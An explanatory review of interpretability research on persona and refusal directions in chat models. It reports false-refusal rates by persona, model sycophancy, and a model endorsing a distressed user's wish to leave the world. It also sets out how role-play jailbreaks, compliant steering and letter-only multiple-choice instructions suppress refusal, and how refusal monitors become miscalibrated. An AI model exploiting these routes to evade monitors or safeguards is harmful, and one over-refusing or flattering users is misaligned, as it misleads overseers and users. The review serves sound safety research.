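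Both sets of responses answer the same questions, so subtracting their activations removes most of the information about topics such as job loss or friendship. The filter removes responses in which the model ignored its instructions. It also limits which directions researchers can make, since a model that refuses to display a trait leaves them few responses to average. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that the standard procedure could not extract some directions, although researchers could recover one by transferring it from a related fine-tuned model.

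*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) used nearly the same method but averaged the activations at a different place.

| | Karny and colleagues | Zhong and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B |
| Instructions per side | 5 | 8 |
| Questions | 40 | 15 |
| Filter | Trait rating above or below 50 | Ratings of at least 50 for trait and coherence |
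| Activations averaged | All response tokens | Last token of the prompt |

When a persona direction is computed from activations at the last token of the prompt, the responses determine which prompts are included, but activations on their words never enter the average. If activations are averaged over the response instead, a direction for empathy comes partly from sympathetic words the model has already written. That may be one reason why Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, report that response averages give stronger persona signals than prompt tokens do. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes both versions, along with an average over the prompt, and uses the response average in its experiments.

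### Scoring a new system prompt

To score a new system prompt, Karny and colleagues take the activation *a* at its final token in layer 20 and project it onto the persona direction *b*:

s = (a · b) / ‖b‖

The model doesn't have to write anything, so the score is available almost at once. But the score can't depend on what the user asks later, so it might indicate that a chatbot will tend to be toxic without showing which questions will lead to toxic answers.

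The range of raw scores varied widely between traits, so Karny and colleagues had Haiku write 50 prompts per trait that expressed the trait or its opposite as strongly as possible. They then divided positive scores by the highest score they could obtain, and negative scores by the size of the lowest. The results run from −1 to 1, and their interface displays a score of 0.3 for empathy as 30% "empathetic".

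This rescaling doesn't move the zero point, and a score of zero doesn't necessarily mean the model is neutral on the trait. In the earlier example, the savings question had a projection of 2.0 onto the caution direction with no system prompt, so by this rule the model would count as cautious before anyone had asked for caution. Another problem is that the direction comes from response tokens but the score comes from a token in the system prompt. Activations at these positions can differ for reasons unrelated to the trait, which could move every score up or down.

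Ma and colleagues avoid the first problem by measuring from the average on the negative side. If v is the positive average minus the negative one, the position of an activation h is

w = (h − negative average) · v / (v · v)

which is 0 at the negative average and 1 at the positive one. In the savings example, the averages were (1, 1) for recklessness and (4, 5) for caution, so v is (3, 4). The activation without the system prompt, (2, 1), has a position of 3/25 = 0.12, and the one with it, (1, 3), has 8/25 = 0.32. Ma and colleagues then convert the position into a rating. If a judge gave the reckless responses 10 on average and the cautious ones 90, the estimates would be 10 + 0.12 × 80 = 19.6 and 10 + 0.32 × 80 = 35.6. The conversion assumes that judged behaviour rises in a straight line between the two averages. They use it to estimate a model's default personality over many inputs, and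 report that it is more stable under rewording than questionnaires are. A stable measure can still be wrong about behaviour.

The scores in *Neural Transparency* were not stable in this way. Shorter prompts got more extreme scores than longer ones with the same meaning, and the scores were reliable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. Karny and colleagues suggest that averaging over more tokens adds noise, but the score they describe uses only the final token. Punctuation more likely matters because a full stop carries little meaning of its own, so its activation can reflect the sentence before it, whereas an unfinished prompt ends on a word whose own meaning affects the score.

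### What *Neural Transparency* tested

To validate the scores, Karny and colleagues had Haiku write 25 system prompts per trait, five meant to express the trait at each level from 1 to 5. They then fitted a straight line relating the level to the score. The line's R², the share of the variation in scores that the level accounts for, was between 0.73 and 0.90 for empathy, sociality, formality, funniness and toxicity, 0.56 to 0.57 for sycophancy and encouragement, and 0.34 for hallucination.

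These figures measure how well the score recovers the level that Haiku was told to write into the prompt. The chatbot answered no questions in this test, and the researchers used the rated responses only to make the directions, so the result is evidence that the model encodes the level, not that the score predicts behaviour. The figures are probably somewhat high, because the researchers chose layer 20 for its average R² on the same 25 prompts per trait, and Haiku wrote the prompts for both making and testing the directions. A person could probably sort most of these prompts by level just by reading them. The check would be most useful for a trait that nobody deliberately requests, such as hallucination, but the fit was weakest for hallucination.

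The level of a trait in the prompt can be a poor predictor of the response. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared the agreeableness of assigned personas with how sycophantically 13 models answered. In nine models, more agreeable personas gave more sycophantic answers, with a correlation of 0.868 in Llama 3.1 8B. But Qwen 3 0.6B was sycophantic every time, whatever its persona, and in GPT-OSS 20B more agreeable personas tended to be less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.475. Even with a perfect internal reading of the persona's agreeableness, anyone who assumed that agreeable personas are more sycophantic would have predicted the wrong direction for GPT-OSS 20B.

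*Neural Transparency* also includes a study of 80 people, who each wrote a system prompt for an emotional support companion, predicted its traits and then chatted with it for up to ten minutes. Their predictions differed significantly from the persona scores on 11 of 15 traits. They expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty than the scores indicated, and less sycophancy and seriousness. Karny and colleagues conclude that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave, but inaccurate scores could also explain the mismatch. The two scales also differ, since a score of 1 represents the most extreme prompts that Haiku wrote, while participants decided for themselves what the top of their ten-point scale meant. The order of the predictions agreed better with the scores, and the correlation for empathy was 0.683. Karny and colleagues saved every conversation, so rating the chatbots' replies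 could show whether the predictions or the scores were more accurate.

Participants who saw their scores before chatting rated the display as helpful (5.98 out of 7). Compared with the control group, they did not revise their prompts more often, end up with different persona scores, or feel more confident about predicting unintended behaviour. They trusted their chatbots more after the chat than the control group did (5.60 against 5.13 out of 7, p = 0.042). However, this was the only one of ten questionnaire comparisons with a p-value below 0.05, and the change in trust from before to after the chat did not differ between the groups. If the effect is real, it calls for caution, because the display would be raising trust without evidence that its scores predict behaviour.

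### Comparing readings with responses

*Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) tested how well probes predict sycophancy in reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. At the last token of the prompt, the probes predicted whether a response would be sycophantic with only 55% to 68% accuracy. Accuracy was 8 to 18 percentage points higher at the end of the passage in the reasoning where the model committed to agreeing with the user. If the tendency forms during the reasoning, a probe reading taken before the model starts writing can't fully capture it.

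The comparison also included classifiers that saw only the text the model had written so far, and the internal probes were not always more accurate than these. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe was 15.2 points more accurate than the text classifier, but in Falcon-H1R the text classifier was 8.7 points more accurate than the probe.

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tested a persona direction for "evil" as an alarm during training, which changes the weights instead of the prompt. The two versions of the alarm with the lowest false-alarm rate (8.4%) missed 14.7% and 16.6% of the dangerous cases. The direction is informative about behaviour, but a monitor that tracked seven traits balanced misses and false alarms better.

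A model's activations and its text can also lead to different conclusions about it. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) elicited several kinds of sycophancy and checked which one the model's neutral state most resembled. The model's activations were closest to a conflict-avoiding kind 84.7% of the time, but its text was closest to that kind only 20.8% of the time and usually resembled strategic ingratiation. The text comparison used a separate model to represent meaning, so some of the disagreement may come from the difference in measures.

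### The assistant axis

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied a direction in a model's activations related to how far the model has moved from its usual character. They tested Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B with 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 responses. Another model judged whether each response played the role fully, partly or not at all, and the researchers averaged the response activations for the roles with enough usable responses. They also collected 1,200 responses from each tested model in its usual character, the Assistant, using four neutral system prompts or none.

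The assistant axis is the average for the Assistant minus the average of the fully played roles. It resembles the main line along which the roles differ, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Evaluators, reviewers and consultants lie towards one end of that line, and bards, ghosts and leviathans towards the other. The Assistant is 3% of the way in from the evaluators' end. The order of the roles along the line is very similar in the three models, with correlations above 0.92.

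Lu and colleagues tested whether position on the axis predicts behaviour. They combined the 275 roles with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges, then continued each exchange separately with each of 440 harmful questions. When the first response's projection on the axis was further from the Assistant, a larger share of the second responses tended to be harmful, with a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 depending on the model.

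This test compares the internal reading with the model's behaviour, but the reading comes from a response the model has already written in its role, so it can't score a system prompt before use. The correlations account for 15% to 27% of the variation among opening exchanges. Responses at the Assistant end were rarely followed by harmful ones, but a large distance from that end did not necessarily mean harm. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

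The researchers then tracked the reading through conversations of up to 15 turns. Other language models played the users, and the model under study had no system prompt. The reading stayed in its normal range in coding and writing conversations, but moved well away from the Assistant end in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. All three models showed this pattern with all three simulated users.

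The model's position depends mostly on what the user has just asked, although Lu and colleagues' term for this, persona drift, suggests a gradual slide. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position during its next response, but for only about 10% of the change from its previous response. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who helped with insider trading, and its position returned to the normal range after a series of practical questions. Qwen then refused half the time when the user asked about a fake passport, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests.

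Models can lose an assigned persona too. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work by Li and colleagues in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. Lu and colleagues attribute this drift to the model paying less attention to its system prompt over time. A score computed only before the conversation begins would not reflect either kind of change.

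In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for SAE features behind these shifts and found some that switch a model between detached answering and immersed role-play. When users of the ordinary Assistant expressed strong emotions, Gemma-3-4B sometimes entered the immersed state immediately, while Llama-3.1-8B moved into it over several turns. They also found that role-playing personas keep a core of features associated with the Assistant and add others in later layers, so a low reading on the assistant axis doesn't necessarily mean that the Assistant's features are gone.

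### Limiting the reading

Lu and colleagues tested whether the position on the axis matters by setting a minimum for it, a method they call activation capping. With v as the axis, scaled to a length of 1, and τ as the minimum, they replace each activation h with

h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the projection is above τ, the minimum in the formula is 0 and nothing changes. If it is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ.

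They applied this at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80 while the models responded to jailbreaks that assign a harmful persona. This reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Without capping, these jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time across the three models, so a reduction of that size would leave about a quarter to a third of responses harmful. The researchers chose the layers and the minimum based on results from these same evaluations, so the results probably overstate the benefit.

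The minimum was close to the Assistant's average. If ordinary responses are spread evenly around that average, about half would fall below the minimum, so capping would affect many ordinary responses as well as rare extremes.

Lu and colleagues also replayed some worrying conversations with the same user messages. In one, Llama's original reply had endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, the reply acknowledged the distress and suggested contact with other people. This is better evidence of mediation than a correlation would be, but the main comparison is with an uncapped model. Capping an unrelated direction in the same way would show how much of the effect depends on this particular axis. Zhong and Li's experiments on refusal do include a random direction as a control.

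### Character, style or wording

A persona direction may reflect a character's dispositions, the way the character writes or the words of the prompt that created it. These are hard to separate on the assistant axis. Bards and ghosts write more poetically than reviewers, so the axis could partly measure poetic language. Requests for a particular authorial voice lowered readings on the axis, and pushing Llama and Gemma far from the Assistant end produced mystical prose. However, moderate steering changed more than style, because it also changed what the models claimed about themselves. With an economist's system prompt, Qwen normally said that Alibaba had developed it, but when steered away from the Assistant, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo.

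Rewording texts is a simple way to test whether a result depends on particular words. For each of five personality traits, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, wrote 500 pairs of texts showing opposite reactions to the same situation, and found an SAE feature that separated the two sides. They then rewrote the pairs with different vocabulary and sentence structure. The table shows how many more of the 500 texts on one side activated the feature than of the 500 on the other.

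| Trait | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 316 | 329 |
| Extraversion | 319 | 298 |
| Agreeableness | 157 | 160 |
| Neuroticism | 274 | 151 |
| Openness | 132 | 95 |

All five features passed the researchers' threshold of 80. But the gap for neuroticism fell by almost half, so that feature seems to depend partly on wording. Danilov and colleagues used a lighter test. They changed "You are" to "You're" or "Respond as" and dropped features that no longer responded consistently.

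Changing the type of text is a harder test. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) derived a direction for "evil" from each of character descriptions, dialogue and narration, in models without chat training. The average evil rating across the three types of text was 1.6 without steering, and steering with each direction raised it by 10 to 13 points. The dialogue direction had no clear effect on narration, but every other combination raised the rating, so the directions share something that doesn't depend on the format.

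Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, separated persona from style by keeping the response fixed. Qwen2.5-14B wrote a response under a neutral prompt, then processed the same text twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as reckless and once after one that described the speaker as cautious. Because the response tokens were identical, differences in their activations could not come from how the response was written. Nadaf did the same for contrasts of style and topic and compared the resulting sets of directions. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), persona scored 0.182 with style and 0.097 with topic, against about 0.0016 for random directions. In this model, the persona directions are therefore mostly, but not entirely, distinct from the style directions. The method doesn't control for the wording of the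 system prompt, since the model can carry the word "reckless" forward into the activations of the response, so it also needs a test with reworded prompts.

Zhong and Li found that steering with opposite traits had roughly mirror-image effects on hostility and emotional attunement, and they argue from this that their directions represent dispositions. But a judge's ratings of these qualities may depend heavily on tone. A direction can also fail to do what its label suggests. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026), steering a trait upwards lowered the model's score for that trait on a personality questionnaire. Routine checks of the model's output had missed this.

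Prompts that set character and style against each other would be more informative, such as one describing a kind adviser who writes curtly and another describing a selfish adviser who writes warmly. An internal measure of kindness should score the first adviser higher, unless it is tracking warm style instead. The test should then be whether the measure predicts behaviour that tone can't affect, such as how the model divides a sum of money. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) comes closer to such a test by constructing an altruism direction for Qwen 2.5-7B and studying strategies in games, where a model can show altruism through its choices.

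## How do personas and instructions change refusal inside the model?

Refusal is easier to count than kindness or altruism because chat models usually decline in a few stock phrases. A persona can raise or lower the refusal rate. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), a "Safety Monitor" persona increased the share of jailbreak attempts that a model refused from 53.2% to 70.9% on one benchmark. Jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character with no restrictions lower it. Personas can also cause false refusals, in which a model declines a harmless request.

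### Personas and false refusals

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured false refusals in 16 open-weight models. It used 15 personas, each defined by a gender, race, religion or disability, such as "a Muslim person". The models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, rate how polite a text is, or rate how offensive it is. Each task had nine wordings, combining three phrasings with three response formats. One format left the answer open, another asked for only a label, and the strictest also told the model it had to pick one of the options.

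The researchers tested each text with about ten random combinations of persona and wording, out of a possible 135, which gave 127,010 prompts per model. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

The average rate of false refusals was 1.4% for the logic task, 5.6% for politeness and 14.7% for offensiveness. Differences between models were much larger. On the offensiveness task, Qwen2.5-32B never refused and Llama2-13B refused 87.4% of the time. Averaged over models and tasks, the rates for personas ranged from 4.2% for an able-bodied person to 14.7% for a Black person. The second-highest rate was for a White person, at 12.3%, although Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues suggest that vulnerable groups are particularly affected.

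They also fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a refusal when the others stay the same. A factor with a coefficient of c multiplies the odds by e^c.

| Factor | Compared with | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness task | Logic task | 4.16 | 64 |
| Politeness task | Logic task | 2.06 | 7.8 |
| Black persona | Baseline persona | 2.62 | 14 |
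| White persona | Baseline persona | 2.18 | 8.8 |
| Muslim persona | Baseline persona | 1.31 | 3.7 |
| Llama3-8B | Llama2-13B | −3.59 | 0.03 |

The largest coefficient was −19.34, for two Qwen2.5 models. Its exact size means little, because when a model never refuses, the best-fitting coefficient is infinitely negative and only the regression's penalty on large values keeps it finite. In a separate analysis, the choice of model changed the refusal rate most, followed by the task, the persona and the wording. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues conclude that earlier work probably overestimated the effect of personas.

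However, this ranking compares personas only with one another, not with a prompt that has no persona. In some models, adding a persona accounts for nearly every refusal. Qwen1.5-32B falsely refused 17.27% of offensiveness prompts with a persona and none without one. For Gemma2-9B, the rates were 13.18% and 0.03%. Six other models did not refuse in either case. The effect of adding a persona therefore depends heavily on the model, and a regression with one coefficient per persona for all models can't show that.

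The small average effect of wording also hides the fact that telling a model to give only a label can reduce refusals in one model and increase them in another. Each response format made up about a third of the prompts. Qwen1.5-32B refused 52.0% of the offensiveness prompts that left the answer open, which accounts for its entire average of 17.3%, so it almost never refused when the prompt required a label. Llama2-13B refused 74.3% of the open prompts, less than its average of 87.4%, so it must have refused about 94% of the prompts that required a label.

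These prompts ask how a member of a group would classify a text, so the persona describes neither the model nor its user. A model might refuse because it treats the question as a request to stereotype. The results don't show how a system prompt such as "You are a Muslim person" would affect refusals, and they don't include activation measurements.

### The refusal direction and its revisions

In 2024, researchers reported that a single direction mediates refusal in 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. This direction is the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, and removing it reduced their refusals of harmful ones. These results suggested that if the activation just before the answer has a high projection onto this direction, the model should be about to refuse.

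Such a direction can mix harmfulness with refusal, because harmful requests differ from harmless ones both in their content and in how the model responds. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) separates the two. Steering the request's tokens along a harmfulness direction changed how the model interpreted the request, but steering the same tokens along the refusal direction had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that the model may process refusal only at tokens after the request, such as those that mark the end of the user's message.

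The result also depends on where in a layer researchers measure the direction. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) could control refusal with directions estimated from a layer's output before the model adds it to the residual stream, but directions estimated from the residual stream itself produced degenerate text. They also found that refusal directions transfer between transformers and attention-free models after a rotation aligns the two activation spaces, which suggests that different architectures learn a similar representation of refusal.

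*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found that a single direction still affected refusal in four models that write out their reasoning, but that it was harder to separate from their general abilities than in ordinary chat models. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond a Single Direction* that the written reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusal, and point out that the internal state changes as the model reasons.

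Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. A request may be incomplete, ask for something the model can't do, or assume the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 sets of prompts in three models with seven to nine billion parameters. The sets covered these cases, several kinds of harmful request, and harmless requests that sound harmful.

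In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between pairs of these directions was typically between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were almost perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for refusals of incomplete or impossible requests. Most of the directions were computed by subtracting the same average for harmless prompts, which tends to make them look more alike, so the kinds of refusal may differ more than these figures suggest.

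Despite these differences, steering along any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. The test used 200 prompts, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of those that called for refusal and half of the harmless ones. With steering, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the prompts that called for refusal and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, depending on the direction. Steering therefore made the model more likely to refuse, but no better at choosing what to refuse. Any two directions that promote refusal will look alike when the model refuses almost everything, but Joad and colleagues report a similar trade-off at lower steering strengths.

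The form of the refusal did change. The direction from requests that treat the model as human led it to emphasise that it is not human, while the direction from incomplete requests led it to express confusion briefly. Directions from harmful requests led to moral judgements, professional disclaimers or warnings about illegality.

Steering along different directions can increase refusal equally if they share a component. Suppose two directions are each an equal mix of a shared refusal direction and a direction of their own, with all three perpendicular to one another. The two mixed directions then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Steering by 10 along either one moves the activation by 10/√2, or about 7, along the shared direction, so both increase refusal equally. The rest of the movement differs between them and could affect the style of the response. Joad and colleagues found a similar structure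 in SAE features. Many kinds of refusal share a small core of features, while a larger number of features are specific to one or a few kinds. Random features had much weaker effects.

The directions are less interchangeable when researchers remove them. With the safety direction removed, models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests they decline for other reasons. The paper also reports that safety refusals collapsed, which is hard to reconcile with one of its tables. In that table, which is based on a combined set of prompts, removing the same direction changed only 1.8% to 14.1% of refusals, depending on the model.

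A monitor's reading along a refusal direction made from harmful requests may therefore stay low when the model is about to decline for another reason, such as missing information. A low reading is evidence only against the kinds of refusal that the researcher used to make the direction.

### Instructions that shift the reading

An instruction can lower refusal without mentioning safety or a character. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that neutral instructions made models of various types and sizes less likely to refuse harmful requests. In Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers computed directions for refusal, harm and the presence of instructions, and found that these carry partly overlapping information. The neutral instructions also changed the geometry of refusal. Steering with a refusal direction computed without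 them was not enough to restore refusal when the instructions were present.

Directions related to instructions but not to refusal restored refusal, possibly by counteracting the instructions' effect. The internal analysis covers only one small model, but it raises a problem for any monitor whose direction and cut-off were chosen under a different system prompt.

Suppose that under one prompt, the average projection is 4 for requests the model refuses and 0 for requests it answers. A monitor might predict refusal when the projection is above 2. If a new prompt lowers every projection by 3 without changing what the model refuses, the averages become 1 and −3, and the monitor will usually predict an answer, even for requests the model refuses. Moving the cut-off to −1 corrects this. If the new prompt instead rotates the direction that separates the two groups by 60 degrees, the gap between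 the averages along the old direction shrinks from 4 to 4 × cos 60° = 2. The groups will then overlap more, and no new cut-off can fully restore the monitor's accuracy.

In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, with and without multiple-choice options. The model almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even when it refused the open versions most of the time.

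To find out why, they took 154 questions that the model usually refused when they were open-ended but answered correctly when they were multiple-choice. When they presented only the question and options, the probability that the model started its response with "I", its usual first word in a refusal, was about 0.5. Adding a sentence about the task, such as "Choose the one correct option", left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding an instruction to reply with only a letter reduced it to about 0.05. This instruction worked equally well in the system prompt and in the user's message.

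The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between the activations and a refusal direction that they had computed from a different set of prompts.

| Prompts given to Llama-3.1-8B | Cosine with the refusal direction |
|---|---|
| Harmless reference prompts | about 0.03 |
| Hazardous questions, multiple choice | 0.035–0.038 |
| The same questions, open form | 0.11–0.12 |
| Harmful reference prompts | about 0.34 |

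The multiple-choice questions have almost the same reading as harmless prompts, which fits the model's behaviour. The open questions show the calibration problem. Their reading moves in the right direction, but its level depends on the kind of question. A monitor with its cut-off halfway between the two reference values, at 0.185, would predict that the model answers a typical open question in this group, but the model refused these questions more than half the time.

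To test whether choosing a letter competes with refusing, Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The probability of a response starting with "I" rose from less than 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads in the same layers changed it little. This is causal evidence for some competition, but most of the instruction's effect remained. In Qwen3-8B, disabling such heads did not bring refusal back, and the difference between the readings was small and noisy.

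Questioning something instead of stating it can also lower the reading along the refusal direction, though the change in wording might seem unimportant. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) found this drop in 99 of 105 samples, and affirming the statement afterwards recovered only 63% of it. In 13 selected cases, moving the activation along the refusal direction restored refusal 11 times, while a random movement of the same size restored it once, so the effect in those cases was specific to that direction.

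### Does a persona prevent refusal from forming?

A system prompt that tells a model to be an obliging expert could reduce refusal by preventing the model from forming a tendency to refuse, or by letting the tendency form but stopping it from affecting the answer. The difference matters for monitoring because the projection of the model's activations onto the refusal direction should fall in the first case but could stay high in the second.

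Zhong and Li argue that a persona affects expression, in the model's later layers. They made a "compliant" direction by contrasting instructions to answer fully with instructions to withhold information, deflect or refuse. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B along this direction while the models responded to 313 harmful requests under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". The refusal rate fell from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen.

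Most of the lost refusals in Llama did not become harmful answers. Automatic judges flagged 42.2% of the steered model's responses as harmful, and another 56.2% fell into a category the paper labels "degenerate" and describes as typically incoherent or off-topic. The label covers any response that was neither recognised as a refusal nor flagged as harmful, so it may also include coherent, harmless responses. Even without steering, 25.9% of Qwen's responses fell into this category. On 50 harmless questions, the steered models remained entirely coherent, so the steering did not damage their output in general.

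To check whether the compliant direction simply points away from refusal, Zhong and Li measured its cosine similarity with the refusal direction, which was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. They call the two directions approximately orthogonal and conclude that direct cancellation can't explain the result. But in magnitude, these similarities are more than ten times the roughly 0.016 typical of random directions in these models. Moving an activation by 10 along the compliant direction would lower its projection onto the refusal direction by 1.8 in Llama and 2.8 in Qwen. Whether that is enough to prevent a refusal depends on the steering strength and on the gap between requests the model refuses and those it answers. Steering while holding the refusal projection constant would show how much of the effect comes from this overlap.

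They also compared the refusal direction with their own version of the assistant axis. The cosine similarity was −0.118 in Llama and −0.060 in Qwen, so moving an activation towards the Assistant end would slightly lower its projection onto the refusal direction. Lu and colleagues reduced harmful responses by keeping models near the Assistant end, but this probably did not work by directly raising that projection. However, Lu and colleagues used larger models, and the relationship may be different there.

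### Testing the claim about late layers

Zhong and Li's main evidence comes from removing the compliant direction again at different layers. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

| Condition | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 97.4 | 69.0 |
| Steering only | 1.6 | 31.9 |
| Direction removed two layers before the steering | 1.9 | 28.1 |
| Direction removed at the same layer | 96.8 | 67.1 |
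| Direction removed two layers later | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Direction removed four layers later | 49.8 | 38.3 |
| Random direction removed two layers later | 1.6 | 32.3 |

The paper emphasises the recovery to 96.8%, but that result follows from the design. If *v* is the compliant direction, scaled to a length of 1, steering changes an activation *h* to *h* + *cv*. Removing the direction at the same layer subtracts the whole projection, (*h* · *v* + *c*)*v*, and leaves

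*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

The steering strength *c* no longer appears, so this condition measures refusal in an unsteered model without its usual component along *v*. The small difference from 97.4% suggests that this component at that layer has little influence on whether Llama refuses under an ordinary system prompt. This result doesn't show where the steering has its effect.

Removing the direction two layers before the steering can't help either, because the software adds the direction afterwards. This removal would have failed wherever Zhong and Li had steered, so its failure doesn't support their interpretation that the effect belongs to a narrow band of late layers.

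In Llama, removing the compliant direction two layers after the steering restored refusal to 85.9%, while removing a random direction at that layer left it at 1.6%. Most of the steering's effect therefore still depended on the compliant direction at that layer. Two layers further on, the same removal restored refusal to only 49.8%, probably because the added component had already changed other parts of the activation in the layers between. In Qwen, removing the direction two layers after the steering raised refusal above its unsteered level, so the removal may itself encourage refusal there.

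These results show that adding a compliant direction about two-thirds of the way through the model can reduce refusals through its effect on the later layers. They don't show that a persona leaves the formation of refusal intact, because the earlier layers ran as they would have without a persona, whereas a system prompt can influence every layer.

Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction to the steered models. In Llama, adding it at an earlier layer gave a refusal rate of only 2.6%, while adding it at one or two later layers raised the rate to 42.8% and 65.5%. They take this as a sign that the persona acts after the model has computed refusal. But the early addition seems to have caused a different problem. A safety classifier flagged 98.1% of the resulting responses as unsafe, although another judge found almost no harmful information in them. When the compliant direction was removed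 two layers after the steering, adding the refusal direction early lowered refusal from 85.9% to 31.9%. Because the early addition can itself reduce refusal, the low refusal rate that follows it is poor evidence that the model had formed a tendency to refuse and was prevented from expressing it. Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the direction early may cause a separate failure, and they base their main claim on the removals instead.

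The steering test also lacks a control. The experiment used a random direction only for removal, so it doesn't show whether adding a random vector of the same size would also have reduced refusal. The near-total drop in Llama's refusals might partly reflect the size of the added vector rather than its direction.

The compliant direction may also represent a policy about answering more than it represents a character, since several of the instructions on its negative side explicitly tell the model to refuse. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* (2026) found that steering models to be more sycophantic hardly changed how often they refused direct harmful requests. Sycophancy is another way of accommodating the user, so this suggests that a generally obliging manner does not by itself stop a model from refusing.

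Zhong and Li did not test whether, or how far, a persona prompt moves activations along their direction, or whether that movement would explain a change in refusals. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) studied written personas and scenarios. When these overcame a refusal, harmful and harmless requests could still be told apart inside the model at the request, but the signal associated with refusal was weaker at the start of the answer.

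## Does the model represent how far to trust a user, an instruction or a document?

A model's response can also depend on who seems to be asking. Research on language models uses the word "trust" for at least three things. A model may judge the user's intentions, give one instruction authority over another, or rely on a document instead of what it learned in training.

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she is a student and asks for bullet points, although the system prompt requires full paragraphs. She also pastes in an article that names the wrong city as the capital of France. The model could believe that she is a student, follow the system prompt and repeat the article's mistake. Researchers have proposed separate ways to measure, inside the model, how far it trusts the user, an instruction and a document.

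| Object of trust | What the model has to settle | Proposed reading |
|---|---|---|
| User | Does this person mean well? | A probe or direction for the user's traits or intentions |
| Instruction | Which of two conflicting instructions wins? | A probe for the instruction the model will obey |
| Document | Does the answer come from the text or from training? | A direction, or a set of SAE features, that separates the two kinds of answer |

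The readings come from different prompts and different labels, and there is no good evidence that they measure a single feature.

### The user's intentions

The work on users goes back to *Who's asking?* by Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues (2024). They gave Llama 2 13B, a chat model from Meta, requests for harmful content that another model had reworded to make the harm less obvious. Before each request, they placed about 100 first-person statements describing the user, such as "I value intellectual integrity" for a curious person.

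Without a description of the user, the model responded to 39% of the requests. Most descriptions of antisocial users, such as selfish or power-seeking ones, lowered that share. Of the four prosocial descriptions, only "curious" raised it significantly. The researchers suggest that the model is sceptical of people who praise themselves. However, both prosocial and antisocial descriptions also tended to make it refuse the roughly one in ten requests that the rewording had made harmless. A hundred statements about oneself are an unusual way to begin a question, so the model may have become more cautious without judging the user's intentions.

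They also computed a direction for each trait and steered the model along it, which changed refusal more than the written descriptions did. To find out how the model interpreted a request, they copied the steered activations into a second prompt that asked for the user's motives. When they had steered the model away from selfishness, it described innocent motives. For example, it said that a user who requested misinformation about a current event was trying to make readers think critically.

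This is weaker evidence than it seems that the model's interpretation changed. In these open-ended tests, the researchers copied the activations from the same layer where they had added the direction. The model had not yet processed the request together with the added direction, so the innocent explanation may describe only the direction.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues argue that a persona's effect on refusal can be predicted from geometry alone. At layer 13 of 40, the cosine similarity with the refusal direction was 0.88 for the selfish-user direction, 0.76 for power-seeking and 0.74 for unlawful. But they made all of these directions by contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to questions, and found that directions favouring the same answer word resembled each other whatever the questions were about. Some of the similarity therefore comes from the word "yes". If most of it reflects meaning, the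 selfishness direction would measure almost the same thing as the refusal direction, which is a different problem.

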